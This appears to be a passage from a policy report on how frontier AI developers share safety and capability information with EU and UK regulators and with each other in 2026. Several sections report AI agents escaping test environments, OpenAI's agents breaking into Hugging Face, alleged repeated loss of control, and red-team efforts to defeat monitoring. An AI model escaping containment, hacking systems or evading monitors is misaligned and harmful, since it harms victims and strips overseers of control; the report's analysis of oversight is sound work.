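The Act's strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so they could still be above the threshold. According to European Commission guidance, if more efficient training brought a dangerous model below the threshold, the Commission could designate it on other grounds, such as its test results or number of users.

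artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four extra duties for developers of these models. They must test each model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the computers it runs on from attackers. Much of this resembles what the leading developers had already promised in Seoul or described in their safety frameworks, so complying takes them less work than it would take a company starting from nothing.

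The AI Office's powers go well beyond those promises. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers: asking for information, evaluating a model and requesting measures. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, added an emergency order.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
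| --- | --- | --- |
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | Covers any general-purpose model on the EU market |
| Evaluation | Test a model, itself or through independent experts | It lacks enough information, or is investigating a systemic risk |
| Measures | Tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Interim order | Keep a model off the market before opening a case | Urgent risk of serious damage, and initial evidence of a breach |
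| Fine | Take up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer acted intentionally or negligently; the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine |

Under the July regulation, the Commission can ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that host it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. METR's team at Anthropic has employee-like access too, but Anthropic chose METR. A company can object to an expert the Commission appoints, but the Commission decides whether to accept the objection.

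When choosing experts, the Commission must consider whether they have had contracts with any AI developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR's recent work inside Anthropic would probably count against it. The outsiders who know most about frontier developers may therefore be among the hardest to appoint.

The European Commission's *Article 93* expressly covers restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model, and the July regulation lets the Commission keep one off the market in an emergency. These texts contradict Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, who told MLex (2026) that the AI Office could not restrict models from the European market. He also said that fines were its strongest power. His practical argument is better, that a restriction might achieve little if people in Europe could still reach the model over the internet.

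The maximum fine depends heavily on when it is imposed. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the 3% limit applies to turnover in the preceding financial year, which can be much lower than current sales for a fast-growing company. Anthropic's revenue was $1.38 billion in the third quarter of 2025. If that was typical of the year, a fine imposed in 2026 could be at most about $166 million, slightly less than the company's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum for a fine imposed in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue, and the third quarter alone would add about $509 million to it. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

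The Commission has far fewer people than these powers suggest. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit responsible for using them had 36 people to supervise every frontier developer that sells in Europe. The Commission can demand a model's weights, but the EU is still building its ability to test models, particularly for hacking skills. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave 2027 as the target in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*.

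### Signing the Code of Practice

Companies first had to show their attitude to these duties in the summer of 2025, when the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice explaining how to meet them. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

Most of the large Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that accepted all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu are not on the list, although the EU AI Act applies to any of them that puts a model on the European market.

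Companies that sign the Code can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it, which the Commission says means less paperwork and more legal certainty. Other companies must prove compliance in another way, and Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information and have to answer in more detail. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act applies whether or not a company signs, so a signature is weak evidence that the company welcomed the rules.

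Meta refused to sign the Code anyway. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Euronews (2025) reported his objection that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Fourteen months later Meta signed the White House accord, which commits it to hiring an outside auditor, so it doesn't object to every form of outside checking. It may have preferred its home government, or an agreement with no penalties, but we can't tell which from these two decisions.

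xAI accepted the safety and security chapter alone. Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code* quotes the company as supporting AI safety but calling other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions "an over-reach". This is one of the clearer signs of what a frontier developer finds hardest to accept, because xAI could choose chapter by chapter. It took the one with the tests, incident reports and security rules, and rejected the ones dealing with documentation and training data.

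Other companies signed the transparency and copyright chapters but published little detail. In January 2026, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had described their data only broadly, whereas Hugging Face, which publishes open models, had filled in detailed templates. Details of training data are capability information, but they can also help authors and publishers sue, so fear of competitors may explain only part of the companies' reluctance to disclose them.

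#### What lobbying achieved

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with comments from about a thousand participants, and they held separate workshops with model developers. Between the second and third drafts, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every company must assess to a list of risks to consider. The final text requires outside evaluation of the most advanced models, but a company can skip this if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Campaigners blamed industry pressure for weakening the Code. That is plausible, but the experts also had to keep the Code within the scope of the Act, and it is hard to tell which of these explains a particular change.

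Companies outside the AI industry lobbied too. Kaplan pointed to the "Stop the Clock" petition, in which 40 large businesses asked for a delay to the Act, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The Commission did not delay the rules for general-purpose models, but in November 2025 it proposed postponing the separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment. The EU adopted a postponement in July 2026. Lobbying may have contributed to this, but the AI Office still got its powers over frontier developers on time.

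### Who sees what a company discloses

Signing the Code commits a company to giving the AI Office a good deal that it would not publish, including its full safety framework and a report on the risks of each model. Several other groups can see some of a company's information under the Act and the July regulation:

| Who sees it | What they see | Protection for the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Office | Safety framework, risk reports, serious incidents, answers to questions | Legal duty to protect trade secrets |
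| Experts appointed by the Commission | Whatever the evaluation requires | Secrecy undertakings and a check on the experts' own security |
| Businesses building on the model | Technical documentation | The developer can leave out trade secrets |
| The public | Summary of the training data | The summary need not be exhaustive |
| Another company facing a fine | Documents in the Commission's case file | Usually only that company's outside lawyers and experts see full copies |

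The arrangement in the last row creates a small risk that information will reach a rival. Suppose the Commission proposed to fine OpenAI and had documents from Anthropic in its file. OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read them in full, under secrecy terms, but OpenAI's staff could not. If one of those experts took a job at OpenAI or another company in the same markets within three years of the investigation, the expert would have to tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer had access to the documents. But they would still remember what they had read. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document from the outside lawyers and experts too.

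A company that volunteers documents to the Commission for such a case accepts that others may see them in this way, which gives it a reason to volunteer less. An international inspectorate that punished companies would face the same problem, because anyone it accused would want to see the evidence, and some of that evidence would be other companies' secrets.

Employees can also inform the AI Office without their employer's consent. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced a secure tool for people who work with AI developers to report possible violations. These reports could help the office a lot because it has so few inspectors, and an employee may know what they should ask about.

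### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

When OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped from tests in the summer of 2026, both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in a report by Foo (2026). Article 55 already required companies to report serious incidents, although it is disputed whether these incidents were covered, and the Commission could not fine companies for failing to report until 2 August. These early reports are therefore better evidence that the companies were willing to share information than anything they did after that date.

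At the end of August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the Commission had sent its first requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen said that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Informal talks can therefore spare a company a formal request, at least for a time.

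OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents involving escaped agents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The requests covered outside evaluation, the monitoring of how people use the models, and the companies' security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, and both companies replied.

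Voluntary disclosure did not give the regulator what it wanted, so it had to issue compulsory requests for more. Regulators nearly always want more information than they get, though, and nobody outside the Commission and the companies can see what was missing. The quality of the replies is also unknown. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a Commission spokesperson said in early December that officials were still assessing them. The Commission was preparing to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, and wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Neither company immediately commented.

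#### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The Act exempts the research, testing and development of models that a company has not put on the market or into service. Scannell told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thought it a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports his reading, since it excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market.

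The Commission has two replies. An unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase", but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The OpenAI incident affected some of Hugging Face's customers in the EU. The Commission also told MLex that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. Apollo Research has analysed this second argument in detail and finds several ways the Act could support it, but regards the question as open.

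The wording of the AI Act gives the Commission some support. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent that gets onto the internet is in those conditions even if its developer meant to keep it in a closed environment. Article 55 also requires developers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's development, which would be odd if the law never covered development. Both arguments are stronger for a model that eventually goes on sale than for one that its developer abandons.

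What the AI Office can inspect depends on which of the two replies succeeds. If the Act applies only after an escape, the office can investigate failures but can't inspect the containment beforehand, when inspection would be most useful. If using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, the office could examine models that a company runs for months before selling them. That would give the Commission some of the access that Anthropic has given its embedded evaluators, and it would apply to every developer in the European market.

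Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the Commission's promise to judge each incident case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He said the EU would need to update the law if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. The uncertainty has some advantages for the companies, which can answer questions now and still contest the Commission's authority in court if it fines them. Their cooperation so far therefore doesn't mean that they accept its reading of the Act.

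### Testing by consent

Britain's AI Security Institute cannot compel companies to give it access to their models. Companies began to work with it after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where several of them agreed that governments should test their models. In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 OpenAI let British testers examine unfinished safeguards and versions of its models with some protections removed, neither of which ordinary customers can see.

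In return, the institute's staff looked for ways around the safeguards and privately told the developers what they found, so the developers could fix the weaknesses before criminals discovered them. A government institute can also draw on secret knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks that most private testers lack. It does not sell AI models, so it has no commercial use for what it learns. For a company, this is close to an ideal exchange of safety information, because the company receives most of the benefit and rivals learn little.

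But the company also decides when the exchange takes place. After about two years in which voluntary cooperation had given the institute real access, Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model, an important one. The institute could not order a test or fine the company, so it got no access to that model.

National institutes also cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU. Christoph describes its work as developing shared evaluation methods and documentation standards. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the results. An international body would have to solve that problem before it could fairly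 compare different companies' models.

The exercise is poor evidence of what companies will accept, because Meta had already published Llama 3.1's weights and the institutes could download the model without its help. Joint testing of a closed model would be a harder request, since a company that trusts one government with unreleased work may not trust all the others. It might still agree if one shared test replaced five separate ones.

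### How much market access explains

Anthropic's dealings with the EU and Britain in 2026 offer a rough comparison. Anthropic agreed in June to share its Mythos model with the EU, which had sought access for months, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Virkkunen pointed out that month, in remarks reported by Agence Europe, that the AI Office would be able to compel access in about two months. Three months later Anthropic turned down Britain, which had no law to compel access.

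This fits the idea that companies cooperate when a regulator can close a market to them, but it involves only one company and two requests. The requests also differed, because Anthropic had offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would want to know what the model could do to European computer systems, whereas the British institute wanted to test a new model. Companies also sometimes cooperate without a threat, as they did during two years of voluntary tests in Britain.

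A simple calculation shows what the threat of closure can and can't buy. Let s be the share of its worldwide profit that a company earns in the regulator's market, q the probability that the regulator would really shut it out, and c the cost of complying as a share of worldwide profit. Ignoring fines and reputation, the company does better by complying if

c < q × s

As an example with invented figures, suppose a company earns 20% of its profit in the EU and thinks there is an even chance that the Commission would exclude it for refusing a demand. It should accept any demand that costs less than 10% of its profit. Reports, tests and a few resident inspectors would probably cost much less. An order to hold back its best model worldwide for a year could cost more, and the company might prefer to leave Europe. The example illustrates why companies' cooperation with the AI Act so far is weak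 evidence that they would accept pacing from the same regulator.

A company can also delay or withhold a product in a region instead of meeting the region's terms. Data protection concerns delayed the EU launch of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, some months after its American launch. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU a forthcoming model that could process images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. Both cases predate the AI Office's powers. In June 2026 the US government, not a company, restricted Europe's access to two Anthropic models through export controls.

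Europe wants these models, which makes q smaller. When Virkkunen presented the EU's plan for AI and cybersecurity in July, she said that models with strong hacking abilities must be safe, and added, "And Europeans must have access to use them." European companies need the best models to find weaknesses in their systems before attackers do. A frontier developer knows that a regulator that shuts it out also deprives its own citizens of a useful product.

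An international body with no market of its own would have s = 0 in this calculation. It could still offer useful confidential testing, as the British institute does, and tell each company whether its rivals were being careful. In an assurance game, that information might be enough to win cooperation. If a company preferred to race whatever its rivals did, the body would need its members to close their markets to that company. If members that together accounted for 40% of the company's profit made the same threat, with the same even chance of carrying it out, the company should accept demands costing up to 20% of its profit. To carry out the threat, each member would have to give up the company's models, even if the breach happened on another continent.

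## What rival developers have told each other

Frontier developers have warned each other about dangers without waiting for a regulator. They did this through an industry body, by testing each other's models and by publishing figures they used to keep secret. Most of this was voluntary, so it is better evidence of willingness to share than a reply to the European Commission, although several exchanges also helped the companies commercially.

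### The Frontier Model Forum

The main standing channel between rival developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that started work in July 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a congressional subcommittee that the forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceX, Mistral and the Chinese developers are not members.

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* describes:

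| Category | Meaning | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that make a model unsafe or let people get around its safeguards | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Who the attackers might be and how they might get in |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, acting without human control |

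Only the third category asks members to discuss how capable their models are. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, which first presented the agreement, used the phrase "capability advances", which sounds broader than "capabilities of concern". A company might tell rivals that its new model gives useful advice on making a weapon, but it seems very unlikely to tell them that it has halved the cost of training. The members may have narrowed the scope, or the Forum may only have changed its wording. Outsiders can't check which, because the full agreement is not public.

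About a year after the signing, the Forum reported that members had shared the kinds of information covered, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It had also used the exchange to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, requests that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. It did not describe any particular warning or say how many had been shared. One company may be supplying most of them while the others contribute little, which is the free riding that economists worried about in computer security. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

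In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still called for "clearer frameworks and protections" to encourage sharing, which suggests that signing the agreement had not removed the companies' legal and commercial worries. But an industry body has an interest in asking for legal protection, so the request is weak evidence of how much those worries hold members back.

The best-known use of the Frontier Model Forum protects its members' business at least as much as the public. *Frontier Model Forum: AI Geopolitical Risk Just Got Real* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google announced they were using it to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese developers, along with information about customers who broke their terms of service. The AI Report's *Frontier AI Leaders Unite Against Model Copying by Chinese Competitors* estimates that a distilled copy can reach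 80% to 90% of the original's performance with much less computing power.

Rivals can easily agree to this exchange because a customer caught copying one company's model will probably try another company next. Each company gains from the others' warnings, and the only loser is the customer, who is outside the group. The exchange is therefore weak evidence about whether a member would report something that mainly embarrassed itself. Moving it to an international body would also be awkward, because China might have a seat there.

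### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. The aim was to find problems that a company's own tests might have missed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some of the filters that normally sit between a user and a model, so that the tester could see how the model itself would respond to a dangerous request. Both published their results on 27 August.

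Both companies reported mixed results for the other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason before answering, better aligned than its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse when Anthropic simulated people trying to misuse them. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70% of cases on some tests. This limited their false answers but made them less useful.

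OpenAI and Anthropic each got a second opinion from experts who had built comparable systems, and each gave up little in return. The models were already on sale, so a determined competitor could have bought access and run many of the same tests. OpenAI had released GPT-5 nearly three weeks before the results came out, so most of Anthropic's criticism applied to older products. Neither company let the other test an unreleased model or see how it had trained its models.

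The test scores are also a poor basis for ranking the two developers, because a company designs its tests around the weaknesses of its own models and knows best how to get good performance out of those models.

In the same period, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude but promised to keep access open for safety testing. It said OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, which forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. This is a fairly clear case of a company separating information for safety testing from information for product development. The separation was possible because a safety test needs far less use of a model than product development does.

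There seems to be no public report of a second round. METR's attempts to defeat both companies' monitoring systems in 2026 served some of the same purpose without giving either company access to its rival's systems. A company may prefer that arrangement for testing systems it doesn't sell.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. California's attorney general alleges that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted more than two days. OpenAI informed the European Commission before it told the public. On 26 August it published a report admitting that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

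METR did a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. It could hardly have studied their reasoning without records from OpenAI, so OpenAI probably showed METR more than it told its rivals. The rivals still received a useful warning about a failure that could happen to them, without having to give anything in return.

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that after the incident, on 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had lost control of autonomous agents at least 80 times during testing. It isn't clear how much of the case rests on what OpenAI disclosed, but a cautious lawyer at another developer might still advise disclosing less next time. OpenAI's openness about the incident is only modest evidence of what it would volunteer, because there was a victim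 outside the company and OpenAI had little chance of keeping the incident quiet.

Anthropic disclosed three escapes of its own in more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. It found them by reviewing its records, which gives the disclosure somewhat more weight, whether or not OpenAI's trouble prompted the review. California reported 80 incidents without giving a number of runs, and the state may be counting events that Anthropic would not call escapes, so nobody can tell from these figures whose agents are safer. A common definition of an incident, with a rule for counting runs, would help rivals and inspectors more than another round of separate reports.

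### OpenAI's perplexity scores

In November the developers moved on to sharing information about their models' capabilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the perplexity scores that OpenAI had tracked privately since at least 2019.

Suppose two models read the same line of computer code. The table gives the probability that each assigned to the fragment that really came next, at three points in the line:

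| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First fragment | 50% | 60% |
| Second fragment | 25% | 34% |
| Third fragment | 40% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 2.71 | 2.14 |
| Loss | 1.00 | 0.76 |

The product of the older model's three probabilities is 0.05 (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4), and the cube root of that is 0.368. The model's perplexity is 1 divided by 0.368, and its loss is the natural logarithm of the perplexity. The newer model assigns higher probabilities to the code, so its perplexity and loss are both lower.

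The invented figures are close to OpenAI's real ones. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and about 0.76 at the point where OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know which ones. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a loss in that range is a perplexity of about 2. Small changes in loss can evidently accompany large changes in what a model can do.

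#### What competitors learned

OpenAI released scores for 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use them to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A competitor can make the same calculation and adjust its plans.

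Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although nearly three years separate them. He infers that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. Rivals may already have guessed this, but the scores OpenAI shared give them figures to support it.

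OpenAI did not share the recipe or the private code it used to measure the scores. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the code sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation.

Pachocki acknowledged that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but wrote that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Companies seldom make disclosures that they admit help their rivals. How much this one hurt OpenAI is unknown, and the company may also have gained from shaping the debate, since it was proposing limits on a measure it had used for years. Even so, this is some of the better evidence that a developer will share capability information without being ordered to.

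### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz immediately called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too, and quoted Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanking the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Twelve days after Pachocki's essay, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called this "responding in kind".

OpenAI's disclosure may have been a reply too. In September, Amodei had called for shared safety measures and Anthropic had released figures on its internal research. Pachocki linked to Amodei's essay when he explained why he was publishing. Each company thus went a little further after the other had acted. Google, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have published their own curves.

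Anthropic's disclosure came only a month after it had heavily redacted METR's assessment, in early November. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, has no inside information but strongly suspects that the unredacted version contains Anthropic's perplexity scores. If he is right, OpenAI's earlier disclosure would have led Anthropic to release a version of the scores that it had not let METR, an evaluator working inside the company, publish.

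#### Using a rival's figures against the rival's proposal

Kaplan used OpenAI's scores to show what was wrong with basing a limit on them. He compared the scores with Anthropic's own index of overall capability, in which higher numbers are better. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the examples:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
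| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Loss doesn't measure what models learn in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards them for good outputs. Similarly, three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

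Kaplan raised two further objections, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises. A developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. That last point is useful safety information because other developers can check their own environments.

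The two companies' curves cannot be compared directly, because each company tests on its own code and splits text differently. Suppose two models both give a certain word a one-in-eight chance. If the first treats the word as a single fragment, its loss is 2.08. If the second splits the word into two fragments, the same uncertainty is spread over both, and its average loss is 1.04, even though it predicts the word no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more fragments per word than OpenAI, so a naive common limit would constrain Anthropic first. Anthropic therefore had a commercial reason to criticise the measure, but its criticisms are sound.

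Each company can see how quickly the other is improving but cannot tell from the curves who is ahead. That may be for the best, because in the race models a leader hurries when it learns that a rival is close behind, and curves on different scales reveal little about the gap. Yet Pachocki wants a measure that allows comparison between developers, and Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others on more measures. It wants to track overall capability, how well models evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Better measures would make a limit easier to enforce, but they would also show companies how close their rivals are.

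### Weaknesses in cryptography

Some safety information is dangerous to publish regardless of competition. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes new attacks that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found on two encryption methods. One method was still a candidate for adoption and the other was a deliberately weakened version of a standard cipher, so no system in use was at risk. Anthropic gave the US government and industry partners advance copies, warned the designers of the candidate method in June, and then published full technical papers.

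The companies handled a more serious discovery differently. On 5 December they published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had reported these to the US government. They said the public faced no immediate threat, and that they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or "exact discovery timelines".

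Criminals could use the methods, which is a good reason to hide them. The reason for hiding the dates is less clear, because they might help an attacker work out what to look for but would also show rivals when each company's unreleased models became capable of this work.

It is also unclear how much the two companies told each other. They agreed on a text and on moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027. That cryptography rests on different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. They could have agreed on both without comparing findings. The US government heard from both companies and may be the only party that knows whether they found the same thing.

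*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief called the discovery new and valid. The news therefore passed from the companies to their home government, and from there to an ally. An international body without its own rule requiring companies to report to it would presumably have had to wait for a member state to pass the news on.

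Withholding most of the facts caused alarm. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) describes a week of increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from exposure. Neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or explained how badly the discovery weakened them. Yet every other developer could learn from even the short statement that a good enough model can find such flaws, which may be enough to start some of them looking.

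#### The reported request for a pause

Two days before the statement, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted them to limit future work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) compared the episode to a secret regulatory regime. The NSA has since disputed these reports and denies that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

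OpenAI and Anthropic did not announce a pause. They wrote that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the Times is right, the companies accepted the less demanding part of the request, restricting who could see the findings, and argued in public against the more demanding part, a pause. But they may have paused without telling anyone. I would not put much weight on this episode either way.

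### A common standards body

By then, both companies had been talking to Google about a more permanent arrangement. On 15 September OpenAI said the three were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He expected most of its funding to come from industry, because it would need first-rate staff and a lot of computing power.

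The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers and investment firms in the United States, which pay for it. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and can fine them or expel them from the business. It can do this because the law requires most brokers to join and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. An AI body without that backing would have much less power, since a developer that disliked a test result could leave.

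The companies had reached no consensus on how to proceed, and other developers objected to the plan. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails and said the dispute was over who writes them and who gets to take part. Cohere has its own interest in the dispute, as its safety framework scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed. But as a small Canadian developer, it also has reason to worry about a test that its largest American rivals design and pay for.

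Much depends on who would do the testing. The new body's own specialists would see every member's unreleased models, and some of these specialists would probably have come from those companies or hope to work there later. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, doesn't compete with any developer, but a foreign company might fear that its secrets would reach the US government. Independent auditors would avoid both problems if somebody other than the companies chose and paid them. Whoever does the testing, the plan is for an American institution, so the companies' support for it doesn't mean they support an international one.

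*OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the three companies had quietly worked together for several weeks before Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, revealed it at a briefing in Washington. He compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades, and said that collective safety mattered more than first getting an exemption from competition law.

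### Results travel further than methods

The exchanges do not divide neatly into safety information that companies share and capability information that they keep.

| Information | Who received it | What stayed secret | Did a rival reciprocate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreaks and other attacks | Forum members | Nearly everything, from the public | Members report sharing, but not how much each gives |
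| Signs of model copying and ways to detect it | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | The details, from everyone else | Yes, among the three |
| Safety tests of models on sale | Everyone | Unreleased models | Yes, in 2025 |
| Escapes from tests | Regulators, then everyone | Much of the underlying record | Yes, Anthropic |
| Speed of progress | Everyone | Training methods and the test code | Yes, Anthropic |
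| Flaws in cryptography | The US government in full, everyone in outline | Methods and dates | The two companies acted together |

A better guide to what companies will share is whether the recipient could use the information to catch up. OpenAI published how fast its models were improving but not how it improved them. Anthropic made much the same distinction in its redactions to METR's assessment. Companies have therefore already shared the kind of results a supranational overseer might request, at least when they could choose when to share them. But they withheld how their models were made in every one of these cases, so an overseer that needed this information would be asking for more than they have been willing to share.

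The table also leaves out whatever the companies have kept private. The Forum's exchanges are confidential by design and may be much franker than anything said in public. One commenter argues in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* that managers may find it easier to approve sending sensitive safety research to other laboratories than publishing it, because the risk of bad publicity is lower. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September with a public warning about the industry, had previously worked at OpenAI.

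Refusals to share are just as hard to see, because companies don't announce the warnings they withhold. The public record could therefore make rivals look more secretive or more generous than they are. The Forum could publish how many warnings each member sends and receives each year, which would resolve some of this uncertainty without exposing any secrets.

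## What competition law and governments allow

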